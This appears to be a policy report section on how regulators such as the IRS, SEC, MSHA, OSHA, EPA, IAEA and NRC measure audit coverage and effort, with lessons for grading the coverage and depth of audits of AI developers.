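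Traditional tax audits also differ widely. In a correspondence audit, the IRS writes to ask for proof of a few items, such as a tax credit. In a field audit, an IRS agent visits the taxpayer and may go through several years of business records. According to the IRS *Data Book*, its annual statistical report, the agency closed about half a million audits in fiscal 2024, roughly half the number in 2016. About four in five were correspondence audits.

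The *Data Book* gives an audit rate of about 0.4% for individual returns from tax years 2014 to 2022. This is the share of those returns that the IRS has audited so far. The rate for the most recent years will rise a little, because the IRS usually has three years to audit a return. The 0.4% is not directly comparable with the older figure of 0.7% for 2016, which is the number of audits in one fiscal year divided by the number of returns filed in the previous calendar year.

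### Investment advisers

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees about 15,400 investment advisory firms, and one of its official performance goals is the percentage it examines each year. In fiscal 2023 it examined 2,362, or about 15%, according to Private Funds CFO's *SEC: Private Funds' Assets Exceed Banks'*. It planned 2,282 examinations for 2024 and 2,324 for 2025, or 14% of firms in each year. The SEC could have announced an increase in examinations for 2025 while its coverage rate stayed at 14%, because it expected the number of firms to grow too.

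The SEC's *FY 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* (2025) shows that the agency examined between 14% and 16% of investment advisers each year from fiscal 2019 to 2024, with estimates of 12% for 2025 and 11% for 2026. With 15,400 advisers, 11% would be about 1,700 examinations, over a quarter fewer than in 2023.

The rate was also 11% in fiscal 2016, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC budget request could make it harder for agency to increase adviser*. There were only about 12,000 advisers then, so the same rate now requires more examinations. The SEC expected to reach 13% the following year, after increasing the number of adviser examiners by about 20%. Some of those examiners came from its programme for broker-dealers, firms that trade securities, and the SEC left more of the oversight of those firms to the brokerage industry's self-regulator. The coverage rate for advisers did not reflect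 this shift.

*SEC Enforcement Trends for Investment Advisers* (Boujoukos, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) links the expected fall in examinations to a shortage of staff. It quotes the SEC's inspector general, who reported that 17.8% of staff left in fiscal 2025, more than five times the previous year's rate. The SEC has requested $468.5 million for examinations in fiscal 2027, according to Holland & Knight's *SEC Asks Congress for 11% Budget Cut* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Trump Plan Lowers SEC Exam Funding, Pitches CFTC Fee Offsets* (2026) reports that this is $3 million less than in 2026, a cut of under 1%. Jessica Magee, a lawyer at Holland & Knight, said that newly registered advisers might have to wait longer for their first review.

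Boujoukos and colleagues, lawyers at Morgan Lewis, expect the SEC to cope by doing more examinations remotely, with staff using data to look into specific issues instead of visiting the adviser. Remote examinations may take fewer resources, but the SEC counts them in the same statistics as general on-site examinations. A fall in the coverage rate from 14% to 11% could therefore come with a much larger fall in the time examiners spend on advisers.

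This is only a forecast, and the lawyers give no figures on how the mix of examinations has changed. More remote work would not necessarily be bad. An examiner who compares the fees that 200 firms charge may find overcharging that they would miss on a long visit to one firm. But the SEC may check an adviser's fees remotely without checking its cybersecurity or conflicts of interest.

### Mine inspections

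US law requires the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) to inspect every underground mine in its entirety at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice. Every year from 1977 to 2007, MSHA's division for metal and nonmetal mines, which covers everything except coal, reported missing some of these inspections. In October 2007, MSHA adopted a "100 Percent Plan". For each of the next three fiscal years, the division reported completing every required inspection.

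The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *MSHA Must More Consistently Determine the Number of Required Inspections* (2011) examined the figure for fiscal 2010 and found that 732 of the 13,081 mines due for inspection, or 5.6%, had received only an "attempted inspection". Inspectors arrive unannounced, and many of these mines operate irregularly, so an inspector sometimes finds nobody at work. When that happened, the division's rules cancelled the required inspection. Inspectors could return later, and often did, but did not have to.

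The rule worked by shrinking the denominator of the division's completion rate:

completion rate = inspections completed ÷ inspections required

Suppose a district has to make 100 mine inspections, completes 94 and finds the other six mines idle. Its true completion rate is 94%. But if each visit to an idle mine cancels a required inspection, the district has to make only 94 inspections and can report 100%.

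All 732 mines had reported some work during the year. Of these, 202 reported no more than 200 hours of labour in total, but 43 reported more than 5,000. One mine with an average of ten workers went 685 days between regular inspections. Districts also differed greatly in how often their inspectors went back. Inspectors in the Southeastern district failed to complete a regular inspection at 7% of the mines where they had recorded an attempt, compared with 61% in the North Central district.

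The number of required inspections also depended on how inspectors classified a mine. An "active" mine needed the full number and an "intermittent" one needed half, but the definitions were vague. A mine in the Southeast with five to seven workers counted as active and required two inspections, while a similar mine in the North Central district counted as intermittent and required one. An inspector could set or change a mine's status by ticking a box, without giving a reason or seeking a supervisor's approval, so some inspectors could in effect halve their own workload at a mine.

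The audit followed four written complaints. They alleged that the division had left active mines off its books or misclassified them to reduce the number of required inspections, and that it had recorded inspections that never took place. The auditors confirmed neither allegation. They found no evidence that anyone had intentionally manipulated the list of mines, and the files they sampled contained inspectors' notes and reports for the recorded inspections. But the rule on idle mines affected the published rate much as false records would have.

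The auditors did not test whether the inspections were thorough, although the complaints also alleged that inspectors had not inspected every mine in its entirety. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2007) had tested thoroughness in underground coal mines by checking whether inspectors completed all the critical activities. International Coal News reported that the auditors tested 68 activities from 21 inspections of active mines and found no record that inspectors had performed 15% of them. A mine safety official replied that inspectors should spend their time finding hazards rather than doing paperwork. A missing record does not prove a missed check, and 68 activities is a small sample, but we can still learn more about the depth of the inspections from these results than from a completion rate.

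In 2011 the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) promised to report attempted inspections separately from completed ones. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2023) found that MSHA's budget documents and management plans for fiscal 2018 to 2021 did not separate them. MSHA reported completion rates of 100% for 2019 and 2020 and 99.71% for 2021. The auditors estimated that it failed to complete 1,589 mandatory inspections over the four years. It cancelled 982 of these after visits to idle mines and missed nine. The remaining 598 were an estimate of the failed inspections that inspectors recorded under the wrong activity code.

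The error was modest relative to MSHA's total work, since 1,589 is about 2% of the 78,598 inspections the auditors analysed. The true error was probably larger, because the auditors could not test the more than 9,000 mines whose status had changed. MSHA disputed part of the estimate, arguing that a visit to an idle mine replaces an inspection. The auditors replied that nobody inspects an entire mine during such a visit. The problem has persisted. AIHA (2026), an association of workplace health specialists, reports that the Inspector General was still urging MSHA to improve its controls over mandatory inspections.

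The auditors also noted that MSHA's data did not show whether the agency had cancelled an inspection because the mine was idle or because the operator had denied entry. This distinction matters for AI audits because most developers can still refuse an outside examination. If an overseer approached ten developers, examined six and left the four that refused out of its denominator, it could report 100% coverage.

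### The EU's yearly platform audits

Coverage can reach 100% without any such adjustments and still be hard to interpret. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, companies must pay for an independent audit, at least once a year, of each online platform or search engine that the Commission has designated as very large (at least 45 million monthly users in the EU). If every company complies, coverage is 100% every year, so it doesn't show whether the audits are getting better or worse.

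The first round of reports came out in late 2024. The accounting firms EY and KPMG audited Google's and Meta's services (EY) and TikTok (KPMG). FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI, which sells software for managing AI risks, audited Wikipedia. Accounting firms have long-established professional standards for assurance on matters other than financial statements, while the other two auditors have different professional backgrounds. Under the EU's detailed rules, all of them must reach the same level of confidence in their conclusions, called "reasonable assurance", but they have considerable freedom in choosing tests and samples.

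The scope of an audit varies with the service, because some duties apply only to certain kinds of platform. Wikipedia carries no advertising, so its auditor has no advertisement archive to check, while checking Meta's is a substantial task. Online marketplaces have to verify the identity of their traders, a duty that is irrelevant to search engines. Testing the algorithm that selects videos for each TikTok user takes different skills from checking how quickly a company answers complaints. A full audit of one platform may therefore involve much less work than a full audit of another.

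Some of the duties are also too general to audit without an agreed benchmark. For example, platforms must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks, such as harm to children or to elections. Auditors may draw on the benchmarks that the platform uses to monitor its own compliance, so two auditors could hold similar platforms to different standards and reach the same conclusion. Similarly, a frontier developer in Illinois could choose lax thresholds and pass its audit.

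The overall opinions are hard to compare too. An auditor gives a conclusion on each duty and then an overall opinion, which can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform whose advertisement archive lacked one required field could receive the same opinion as a platform that had done nothing to protect children. If the auditor could not examine something, the report must explain why, but the platform still counts as audited. The law requires platforms to publish the individual reports, although they may remove confidential information. Readers can learn a good deal from these reports, but a count of completed audits or negative opinions leaves out most of what they contain.

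### Do counts push staff towards easy cases?

Besides misinforming the public, a coverage figure may change how auditors work. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom examined what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). A teacher whose pay depends on test scores, for example, has a reason to neglect whatever the tests leave out. Auditing is similar, since anyone can count finished audits but few people can judge how carefully an auditor looked.

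In a simplified version of their model, an auditor spends t₁ hours on completing audits and t₂ hours on digging deeper into what they turn up. The employer can measure only the first activity and pays a bonus of b for each hour's worth of it. The cost of effort to the auditor, C, depends only on the total number of hours. The auditor chooses t₁ and t₂ to maximise

salary + b × t₁ − C(t₁ + t₂)

An extra hour is equally tiring whichever activity it goes to, but it earns b if spent completing audits and nothing if spent on the other activity. With any bonus, however small, the auditor will therefore spend every hour completing audits. Without a bonus, the auditor has no reason to prefer either activity and may as well divide the time as the employer asks. Holmström and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work without extra pay. If so, and if the employer needs both activities,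 the best bonus is zero.

Real auditors usually take some pride in their work, so they would probably neglect depth without abandoning it entirely. The reward also does not have to be money. A manager who expects legislators to ask about a falling coverage rate has a similar reason to prefer short audits.

Suppose an examiner has 1,800 hours a year, a full examination takes 300 hours and a remote single-issue one takes 60. The examiner can complete six full examinations a year. If a manager asks for 14 examinations of any kind, the examiner can meet the target in the same 1,800 hours with four full ones and ten short ones. The count more than doubles, but the number of full examinations falls by a third. The examiner can save more time by choosing small firms with tidy records. To counter this, some regulators give more credit for inspections that take more effort.

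The evidence that agencies choose easier audits to raise their coverage figures is weaker than the theory. The tax case comes closest to showing such a shift. In 2019 Charles Rettig, then head of the IRS, told Senator Ron Wyden that auditing low-income people by post took less time and less experienced staff than auditing the rich, and that the agency had lost many of its experienced auditors. The IRS did choose easier cases, but it blamed a shortage of staff, not a wish to raise the audit rate. The two motives are hard to separate, because an agency short of staff and one chasing a target would both favour easier audits.

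Mine inspectors had both an opportunity and a motive to make coverage look better, since they could reduce the number of required inspections and MSHA had committed to completing all of them. Some districts also went back to idle mines far less often than others. But the auditors looked for intentional manipulation and found none, and a district with more seasonal mines or fewer inspectors might well have gone back less often anyway. For investment advisers, there is evidence only of an opportunity. The SEC counts short and long examinations alike, but nobody has shown that examiners have taken advantage of this. The law fixes the number of audits at the large platforms, so nobody can raise the coverage rate there by hurrying, though an auditor on a fixed fee would still earn more per hour by doing less.

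When the SEC announced its results in April 2026, its current leaders criticised their predecessors for "run[ning] up numbers" of enforcement cases, which are legal actions rather than examinations, according to the National Law Review's *United States- New Sheriff, New Stats* (2026). The criticism is convenient for the agency because its own numbers are falling. The Straits Times' *US SEC enforcement activity plunges two years into Trump administration* (2026) reports that the 348 actions in fiscal 2026 were the fewest since 1991, and that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said such counts were not the "most telling measures" of success.

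Even the lower total mixes very different cases. About 45 of the SEC's 235 standalone actions that year, nearly a fifth, came from coordinated sweeps against firms that had allegedly filed false registration forms, according to Legal 500's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results For Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). Many of these were probably quicker to bring than a complex fraud case. An agency can bring many similar cases even when its leaders play down counts, so a large number of them does not prove that staff were chasing a target.

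None of these cases isolates the effect of counting, because none allows a comparison of the same staff with and without a target. But an overseer of AI developers does not need that proof to design its jobs sensibly. Holmström and Milgrom suggest giving easily measured and hard-to-measure tasks to different people. One team could make short checks of every developer and be judged on how many it completes, while another carries out long audits with no target for their number.

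## How have other regulators measured inspection effort?

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used to measure its work mainly by counting inspections. OSHA said this gave staff a reason to prefer easy cases, so in fiscal 2016 it began giving more credit for inspections that took more effort. Environmental, nuclear and accounting regulators describe examination work differently. An overseer of AI developers could borrow from all of these regulators if it also knows where their methods fail.

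### Weighted inspections of workplaces

NELP's *OSHA Enforcement Activity Declines Under the Trump Administration* (2018), a brief by a workers' advocacy group, quotes OSHA's explanation of why it moved from a plain count of inspections to a weighted one. Under the plain count, an oil refinery inspection that might take months counted for less than visits to several employers on one construction site. In *Revisions to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) Weighting System*, Kapust (2019), then acting head of OSHA's enforcement programmes, wrote that the plain count had "created an unintended incentive to complete less demanding inspections". This is stronger evidence that counting changes behaviour than the tax or mining cases offer, because the agency is admitting its own fault. But neither document gives the number of difficult inspections that OSHA's offices had avoided.

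Under the new system, a routine inspection earned one "enforcement unit" and the most demanding earned up to eight, according to ISHN's *OSHA to change the way it plans inspections*, published at the launch. OSHA kept these weights for four years. The table compares the first and last of those years, using the agency's summaries for fiscal 2016 and fiscal 2019.

| Type of inspection | Units each | Inspections, fiscal 2016 | Inspections, fiscal 2019 |
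|---|---|---|---|
| Significant cases | 8 | 131 | 106 |
| Process safety (such as refineries and chemical plants) | 7 | 234 | 172 |
| Ergonomic hazards | 5 | 69 | 31 |
| Heat | 4 | 187 | 197 |
| Deaths and catastrophes | 3 | 866 | 880 |
| Workplace violence | 3 | 49 | 40 |
| Exposures with no specific legal limit | 3 | 20 | 11 |
| Federal agencies | 2 | 657 | 633 |
| Combustible dust | 2 | 491 | 373 |
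| Sampling of workers' exposure | 2 | 1,582 | 1,192 |
| All other inspections | 1 | 27,662 | 29,758 |
| **Total inspections** | | **31,948** | **33,393** |
| **Total units** | | **42,900** | **42,929** |

The totals also include one-ninth of a unit for each complaint OSHA handled by phone or fax and each "rapid response" investigation, neither of which counts as an inspection.

OSHA (2019) gives the formula behind the weights. It compares a type of inspection with the average inspection in two ways, by how many days it lasts and how many hours of work it takes, and averages the two ratios:

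units = ½ × (average days for this type ÷ 36 + average hours for this type ÷ 27.8)

When the system began, inspections lasted an average of 36 days and took an average of 27.8 hours. If one type of inspection lasts 108 days and takes 139 hours, its ratios to those averages are 3 and 5, so each inspection of that type earns four units, the average of the two ratios.

The weights probably did not change which inspections OSHA carried out. Inspections worth more than one unit fell 15%, from 4,286 in fiscal 2016 to 3,635 in fiscal 2019, while ordinary inspections rose 8%, the opposite of what OSHA wanted. The total number of units rose by just 29, so someone who followed only the total would have missed this shift.

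These figures don't prove that the weights failed. OSHA had no comparison group of offices without them, and NELP reports that the number of inspectors fell from 814 to 764 in the year to January 2018. Without the weights, offices might have dropped even more of the difficult inspections. The total number of inspections also fell by 11% in the system's first year, as one would expect if inspectors were taking on longer cases. But the total had been falling since 2012, and a new requirement for employers to report severe injuries had added to OSHA's workload in 2015.

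Fisher Phillips' *More Dope On OSHA's New Weighted Inspection Process*, a law firm's blog post, relayed a prediction that OSHA would make more use of its "general duty clause", which covers serious hazards that have no specific standard. This did not happen, at least in the four weighted categories tied to that clause (ergonomics, heat, violence and exposures with no legal limit), where total inspections fell from 325 to 279.

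Between fiscal 2016 and 2017, inspections rose from 31,948 to 32,408, but units fell from 42,900 to 41,829. NELP used the fall in units to argue that enforcement was declining, while a defender of the agency could have used the rise in inspections to argue the opposite.

OSHA's way of assigning units also had a flaw, because the number could depend on what an inspector found. OSHA says it gives units for completed inspections, not for citations (formal findings that an employer broke the rules). But a "significant case" was one with a fine of $100,000 or more, according to Fisher Phillips, and OSHA's coding rules identify many heat and ergonomics inspections by the citation or warning letter that followed. An equally thorough inspection of a well-run workplace could therefore earn fewer units. AI auditors would have a similar incentive to find problems if they got more credit for audits that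 found them.

### When weights also reflect priorities

In fiscal 2020 OSHA replaced the weights. Kapust explained that the new units would reflect an inspection's likely impact and the agency's priorities as well as the time it took. OSHA sorted inspections into five groups and multiplied a base weight for effort by a factor for importance.

| Group | Examples | Base weight | Factor | Final units |
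|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Criminal and significant cases | 5.5 | 1.27 | 7 |
| B | Deaths, catastrophes, chemical plants | 2.5 | 2 | 5 |
| C | Planned inspections for falls, electrocution and other leading causes of death | 0.5 | 6 | 3 |
| D | Planned inspections for heat, dust, amputation | 1.5 | 1.33 | 2 |
| E | Everything else | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A Group C inspection takes about half the effort of an average one and earns three times the units. An office that wanted the most units for its effort would therefore choose Group C, which earns six units for the effort of one average inspection, compared with two in Group B. OSHA had good reason to favour these inspections, since falls kill many construction workers. But the new weights brought back some of the incentive to do short inspections that the first weights were meant to remove.

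Offices do not seem to have exploited this. Group C made up 34% of inspections in fiscal 2021 and 31% in fiscal 2023, based on figures in OSHA's summary for 2023. However, the comparison is weak because fiscal 2021 fell during the pandemic.

Changing the weights also meant that totals from before and after the change could not be compared directly. The 32,005 inspections in OSHA's data for fiscal 2016 came to 40,199 units under the old weights and 60,054 under the new ones, a 49% increase for the same inspections. OSHA handled this responsibly by running both systems side by side for several years and applying the new weights to old inspections, so that readers could compare years using the same weights.

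In fiscal 2025 OSHA changed the method a second time and introduced an "Enforcement Impact Index", which it also calculated for earlier years. The index for fiscal 2023 was about 85,500, compared with 62,922 units under the previous system. About 3,300 of the difference comes from investigations that are not inspections. The agency's summary for fiscal 2025 gives only plain counts. Inspections fell by 13% that year, from 34,625 to 30,273, but readers can't tell from the summary whether the remaining ones were longer or shorter.

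Weighted units measure OSHA's output better, but none of these units measures whether workers became safer. Before the weighting began, GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had objected that OSHA mostly measured outputs, such as the number of inspections, instead of outcomes, such as injuries.

### Full and partial evaluations of polluters

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sorts examinations into categories instead of converting them all into one unit. For factories, power plants and other fixed sources of air pollution, it recognises three types of examination, which replaced the older "levels of inspection" in fiscal 2002 (EPA, 2015). EPA sent the current version of the rules to its regional offices in 2016 (Hindin, 2016, *Issuance of the Clean Air Act Stationary Source Compliance Monitoring Strategy*).

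EPA defines a full compliance evaluation as one that covers all regulated pollutants at all regulated equipment in a facility. A partial compliance evaluation covers only some of the pollutants, equipment or rules. An investigation covers one issue in more depth, usually in one part of a facility, and takes more work. "Full" therefore describes the scope of an evaluation, so an investigation of a single chimney can be much deeper than a full evaluation of the whole site.

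State and local agencies do most of the evaluations. The EPA recommends how often they should carry out a full one, depending on the class of facility:

| Class of facility | Full evaluation at least every |
|---|---|
| Major sources | 2 years |
| Very large and complex major sources ("mega-sites") | 3 years |
| Smaller sources close to the "major" threshold | 5 years |

The third class contains facilities that accept legal limits on their emissions to avoid being "major" but could still emit at least 80% of the "major" threshold. The EPA classifies them by what they could emit under those limits, even if they actually emit less. Mega-sites get an extra year because they take so long to evaluate fully. An AI overseer may face the same problem, since the developers it most wants to examine frequently probably also take the longest to examine.

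Suppose a state has 100 ordinary major sources, six mega-sites and 150 of the smaller ones. The number of full evaluations it needs each year is

100 ÷ 2 + 6 ÷ 3 + 150 ÷ 5 = 82

The state evaluated 82 of its 256 facilities, so its annual coverage rate would be 32%, which looks poor even though it met every target. A better measure is the share of *due* evaluations that it completed, which was 82 of 82. But that measure can also mislead, as the mine inspectorate's record shows, because an agency can improve it by reducing the number of evaluations due.

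State agencies can negotiate different inspection frequencies with the EPA's regional offices, for example to deal with a local pollution problem. They also have a say in which facilities their inspection plans include. Very few state and local agencies include the smallest emitters, according to EPA's *State Compliance Monitoring Expectations*, so a perfect completion rate may not cover those emitters.

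The categories also do not show how an agency did the work, so a week on site and a careful reading of the company's own reports could both be recorded as full evaluations. ECOS (2022), an association of state environmental agencies, lists remote video, records reviews and desk audits as ways to monitor compliance. The EPA's strategy allows an agency, in limited circumstances, to judge a facility's compliance without visiting, because facilities report so much about themselves. It also recommends a minimum frequency for visits, to keep some inspectors in the field.

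Partial evaluations can add up to a full one if together they cover everything within the required period. This would be a sensible rule for AI developers, since several specialist assessors may examine a developer at the same time. The four assessors that OpenAI has let in would count as completing a full audit only if their combined work covered every area on a published list. Their work would not meet that standard, because none of them appears to be examining the theft of model weights.

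### Person-days at nuclear facilities

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons, measures inspections in person-days. Its standard safeguards agreement (INFCIRC/153, 1972) defines a person-day as a day on which a single inspector has access to a facility for up to eight hours. A person-year is 300 person-days.

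Paragraph 80 sets the maximum routine inspection for facilities with more than five "effective kilograms" of nuclear material. An effective kilogram adjusts for how useful the material would be in a weapon. One kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the number of effective kilograms is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so 1,000 kilograms of uranium enriched to 4% count as 1.6 (1,000 × 0.04²).

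| Type of facility | Maximum person-days of routine inspection a year |
|---|---|
| Reactor or sealed store | 50 (one sixth of a person-year) |
| Other facility with plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5% | 30 × √E, or 450 if that is higher |
| Any other facility | 100 + 0.4 × E |

E is the facility's inventory or annual throughput in effective kilograms, whichever is greater. A factory that makes reactor fuel from 500 tonnes of uranium a year, enriched to 4%, has an E of 500,000 × 0.04² = 800, so its maximum is 100 + 0.4 × 800 = 420 person-days. A plant with 800 kilograms of plutonium has the same E but falls into the second category, so its maximum is 30 × √800, or about 850 person-days. The agreement therefore allows about twice as much inspection at the plutonium plant, where the material is easier to turn into a weapon.

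Because of the square root, the maximum effort grows more slowly than the amount of material. If the plutonium plant quadruples its stock, the maximum only doubles. This makes sense because much of the work, such as checking the plant's accounts and cameras, does not grow in proportion to the stock. The same is probably true of AI developers. A developer that uses ten times as much computing power as another may have more systems and staff, but it is unlikely to need ten times as much auditing.

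The formula sets a ceiling because governments wanted to limit how much inspection they would have to accept. The IAEA can do less, and under the agreement it must consider factors such as how well a country keeps its own nuclear accounts. Using the formula as a minimum would depart from its original purpose, but an overseer would still find it useful to calculate effort in advance from size and danger.

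A person-day is also a crude measure. An inspector who has access for only an hour is counted as using a full person-day. Time spent at headquarters studying satellite images or analysing samples does not count, because the unit measures only access to the facility. An AI audit could consist mostly of off-site analysis. An auditor who spends a day collecting incident records at a developer's office and three weeks reading them elsewhere has used one person-day by the IAEA's definition.

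The formula's most serious weakness became apparent after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret programme to enrich uranium. The IAEA had been regularly inspecting the nuclear material Iraq had declared, but because the formula calculates effort from declared material, it included no effort for facilities the agency did not know about. In response, the IAEA drew up an additional agreement in 1997 that gives it wider access to information and sites. A measure of effort based on the models a developer declares would have the same gap, which is another reason to check whether the list omits unreleased and internal models.

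### Hours and resident inspectors at reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) oversees the safety of nuclear power plants and measures its work in inspection hours. Under the oversight process that it introduced in 2000, every plant gets a baseline programme of inspections. Each procedure in the programme sets a number of samples, such as pumps to check or fire drills to watch, and estimates how many hours the work should take. Plants with worse results get supplementary inspections, and an unusual event can lead to a special one. The total for a year is therefore

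inspection hours = baseline + supplementary + special

An inspector completes a procedure by examining the required samples, and the hours are only an estimate for planning. This works well because inspectors who finish early have no reason to stretch out the job, and they can keep investigating something odd after the planned hours run out. Managers can also compare planned with actual hours to see where the work was harder than expected.

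More inspection hours do not mean that a plant is safer or that the NRC has overseen it better, because the NRC may add hours when something goes wrong. Suppose two plants are each due 2,000 hours of baseline inspection. The first has a good year and receives only those hours. The second has a serious equipment failure and receives another 600. A reader who sees only the totals might conclude that the NRC had neglected the first plant, so the extra hours need a separate column.

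Since 1978 the NRC has also kept resident inspectors at plants, usually at least two at each site. They have offices there, and federal rules require the company to give them the same immediate access as regular employees. Their position resembles that of the embedded evaluators now working at some AI developers, except that NRC inspectors have legal powers and the company cannot end the arrangement. The NRC normally limits inspectors to seven years at one site, because people who work alongside a plant's staff for too long may come to share their assumptions.

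Inspectors based permanently at a site can still miss a dangerous fault. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin inner lining still held back the pressurised cooling water. The damage had built up for years while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had inspectors based at the plant. The agency's own review found that it had failed to follow up on signs of the leak. Counting the hours its inspectors spent there would not have revealed this failure, because they had enough time at the plant.

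### Inspections of accounting firms

Audit regulators inspect accounting firms at fixed intervals and choose which of each firm's audits to review based on risk. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board must inspect a firm every year if it audits more than 100 companies with publicly traded securities, and other firms with such clients at least once every three years. The UK's Financial Reporting Council also inspects the largest firms yearly and smaller ones on longer cycles.

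In a yearly inspection of a large audit firm, inspectors select some of the firm's audits and usually review only the riskiest parts of each audit's evidence file. A big firm might audit hundreds of listed companies and have a few dozen files reviewed. Coverage can therefore be measured in at least two ways, as the share of firms inspected, which is 100% among the largest, or as the share of audit files reviewed, which is much lower.

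The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators surveys its members, which are national regulators, about their inspection results each year. In its 2025 survey, 35% of inspected files had at least one finding, meaning a significant failure to follow auditing standards. The International Federation of Accountants (IFAC) warns that regulators deliberately pick risky files, so this figure does not represent audits worldwide.

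A simple example shows how much this matters. Suppose firms carry out 1,000 audits, of which 200 are risky and 800 are ordinary. Half of the risky ones and an eighth of the ordinary ones have a serious fault, so there are 100 faulty audits in each group and the true rate is 20%. A regulator inspects 60 risky files and 40 ordinary ones and detects every fault:

| | Audits | Faulty | Inspected | Inspected files with findings |
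|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 200 | 100 (50%) | 60 | 30 |
| Ordinary | 800 | 100 (12.5%) | 40 | 5 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 100 | 35 (35%) |

The regulator reports findings in 35% of files, nearly twice the true rate. If next year it picks 80 risky files and 20 ordinary ones, it should expect findings in about 42 or 43 of them, even though audit quality has not changed. The published rate would also rise if inspectors looked harder and caught faults they used to miss. So a rising rate can mean worse audits, a riskier selection or better inspections.

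The regulator can recover the true rate if it knows how many audits are in each group and chooses files at random within each. It then multiplies each group's rate by that group's share of all audits and adds the results: 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 12.5% = 20%. The American regulator selects some files at random but chooses most based on risk. The survey combines results from many regulators that choose files in their own ways, and its headline figure alone doesn't provide enough information to make this correction.

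A finding means that the auditor did not do enough work to justify its opinion. The opinion may still have been correct, so a finding does not prove that the company's accounts were wrong. Similarly, a finding that an AI developer tested a model badly would not show that the model was dangerous.

### Spending under internal audit

PEFA's public finance indicator weights internal audit coverage by money, but it records only whether an entity is subject to internal audit, not whether auditors did any substantive work there.

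In PEFA's example of three ministries, the weighted rates of 95% and 81% could stay the same even if the auditors had examined no accounts all year, because the weighting, though precise, can be applied to an audit function that does little or no auditing.

PEFA addresses this with separate scores for other things, including the share of planned audits that were completed. An assessor who reads all the scores would notice the idle auditors, but someone who quotes only the coverage figure would not. The same problem would arise in AI if a measure weighted each developer by computing power and counted it as covered once it had signed a contract with an auditor. If the few largest developers signed on the same day, weighted coverage could jump to 80% before anyone had examined anything. A developer should therefore count as covered only when an auditor completes the work.

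### Units for a few dozen developers

OSHA could calculate average hours for each type of inspection because it carries out over 30,000 of them a year, but an overseer of a few dozen AI developers would have too few audits to calculate reliable averages. If it had completed three audits of one type, taking 200, 600 and 2,200 hours, the average would be 1,000 hours, which is not close to any of them. A weight based on that average would be little more than a guess. The overseer would also have to revise its weights often as auditing methods changed, and each revision would cause the same break in the series that OSHA faced in 2020 and 2025.

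Plain staff hours are a better basic unit for such a small group. They need no weights, and a reader can add them up or divide them by the number of developers. But they need a definition, because an hour could be spent with access to the developer's systems or reading documents at home. An overseer could record the two kinds separately. It should also record how much of the analysis AI agents did, in computing time or cost, without converting this into human hours.

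Auditors who report hours should also describe the scope of their work, and the easiest description to borrow is the EPA's distinction between full and partial evaluations. It works for very different developers as long as the list of areas is the same for all of them and includes a rule for areas that do not apply. For instance, if a company never releases its model weights, the auditor should mark open release as "not applicable" instead of "passed". Otherwise a developer with a simple business would appear to have passed more checks than one with a complicated business.

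The EPA's use of different frequencies for different classes would also suit AI developers better than a single annual target. Suppose an overseer wants to fully audit six of its 30 developers every year, ten every two years and 14 every five years. It needs to average 6 + 5 + 2.8 = 13.8 full audits a year. If it keeps to this schedule, it completes 100% of the audits due, although fewer than half of the developers have a full audit in an average year. To stop the overseer from inflating this percentage, someone else should have to approve any change in a developer's class, and a developer that refuses an audit should stay on the list of audits due.

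The IAEA's formula would be more useful for planning than for publication. An overseer could estimate the hours an audit needs from the developer's size and the danger of what it builds, then compare the estimate with the hours spent. The exact formula matters less than setting the estimate before the audit begins, because an overseer that sets it afterwards can always make the hours look sufficient.

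The share of audits with serious findings would be almost meaningless across so few developers. If six of 14 audits produce a serious finding, the rate is 43%, and one more audit with a serious finding would bring it to 50%. But sampling can still work within a single developer. If an auditor draws 50 of a company's 2,000 incident records at random and finds that staff mishandled ten of those incidents, the auditor can estimate that staff mishandled about a fifth of the 2,000, with a margin of error of roughly 11 percentage points. The estimate would apply only to that company and to the incidents its staff had recorded.

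## How can the depth of an AI developer audit be graded?

Staff hours and a list of the areas audited show how much work an auditor did and where, but not how closely the auditor could examine those areas. Brundage and colleagues have proposed grading audits on a scale of four "AI Assurance Levels". Each level combines several aspects of depth that can vary independently.

### The parts of depth

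An overseer can record at least seven things about the depth of an audit: access to models, access to documents and staff, methods, how much evidence the auditor checked directly, duration, staff time, and the auditor's freedom to choose what to examine and publish.

Researchers usually describe access to a model as black-box, grey-box or white-box. Black-box access lets an auditor only send the model inputs and read its outputs, while white-box access also lets them inspect its weights and internal calculations. Grey-box access falls in between, but authors disagree about what it includes. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count the model's written-out reasoning as black-box access and the scores it gives to possible next words as grey-box. Brundage and colleagues classify both as grey-box in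 their glossary, but their table of levels lists both under the "black-box" access of the lowest level. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which covers investigations after incidents, uses "grey-box" for access to system logs, prompts and records of the tools an AI agent used, but not to the model's internals.

An auditor who reports "grey-box" access may have seen a model's internal calculations but no logs, or the reverse. "Black-box" also covers very different situations. One auditor might have only the public product, whose filters and trained refusals can hide what the model is able to do, while another has a version without them. A list of what the auditor could access is safer than these labels. It should give the versions of the model that the auditor could use, and whether the auditor could read the model's reasoning, see its internal activity, retrain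 it and switch off its filters.

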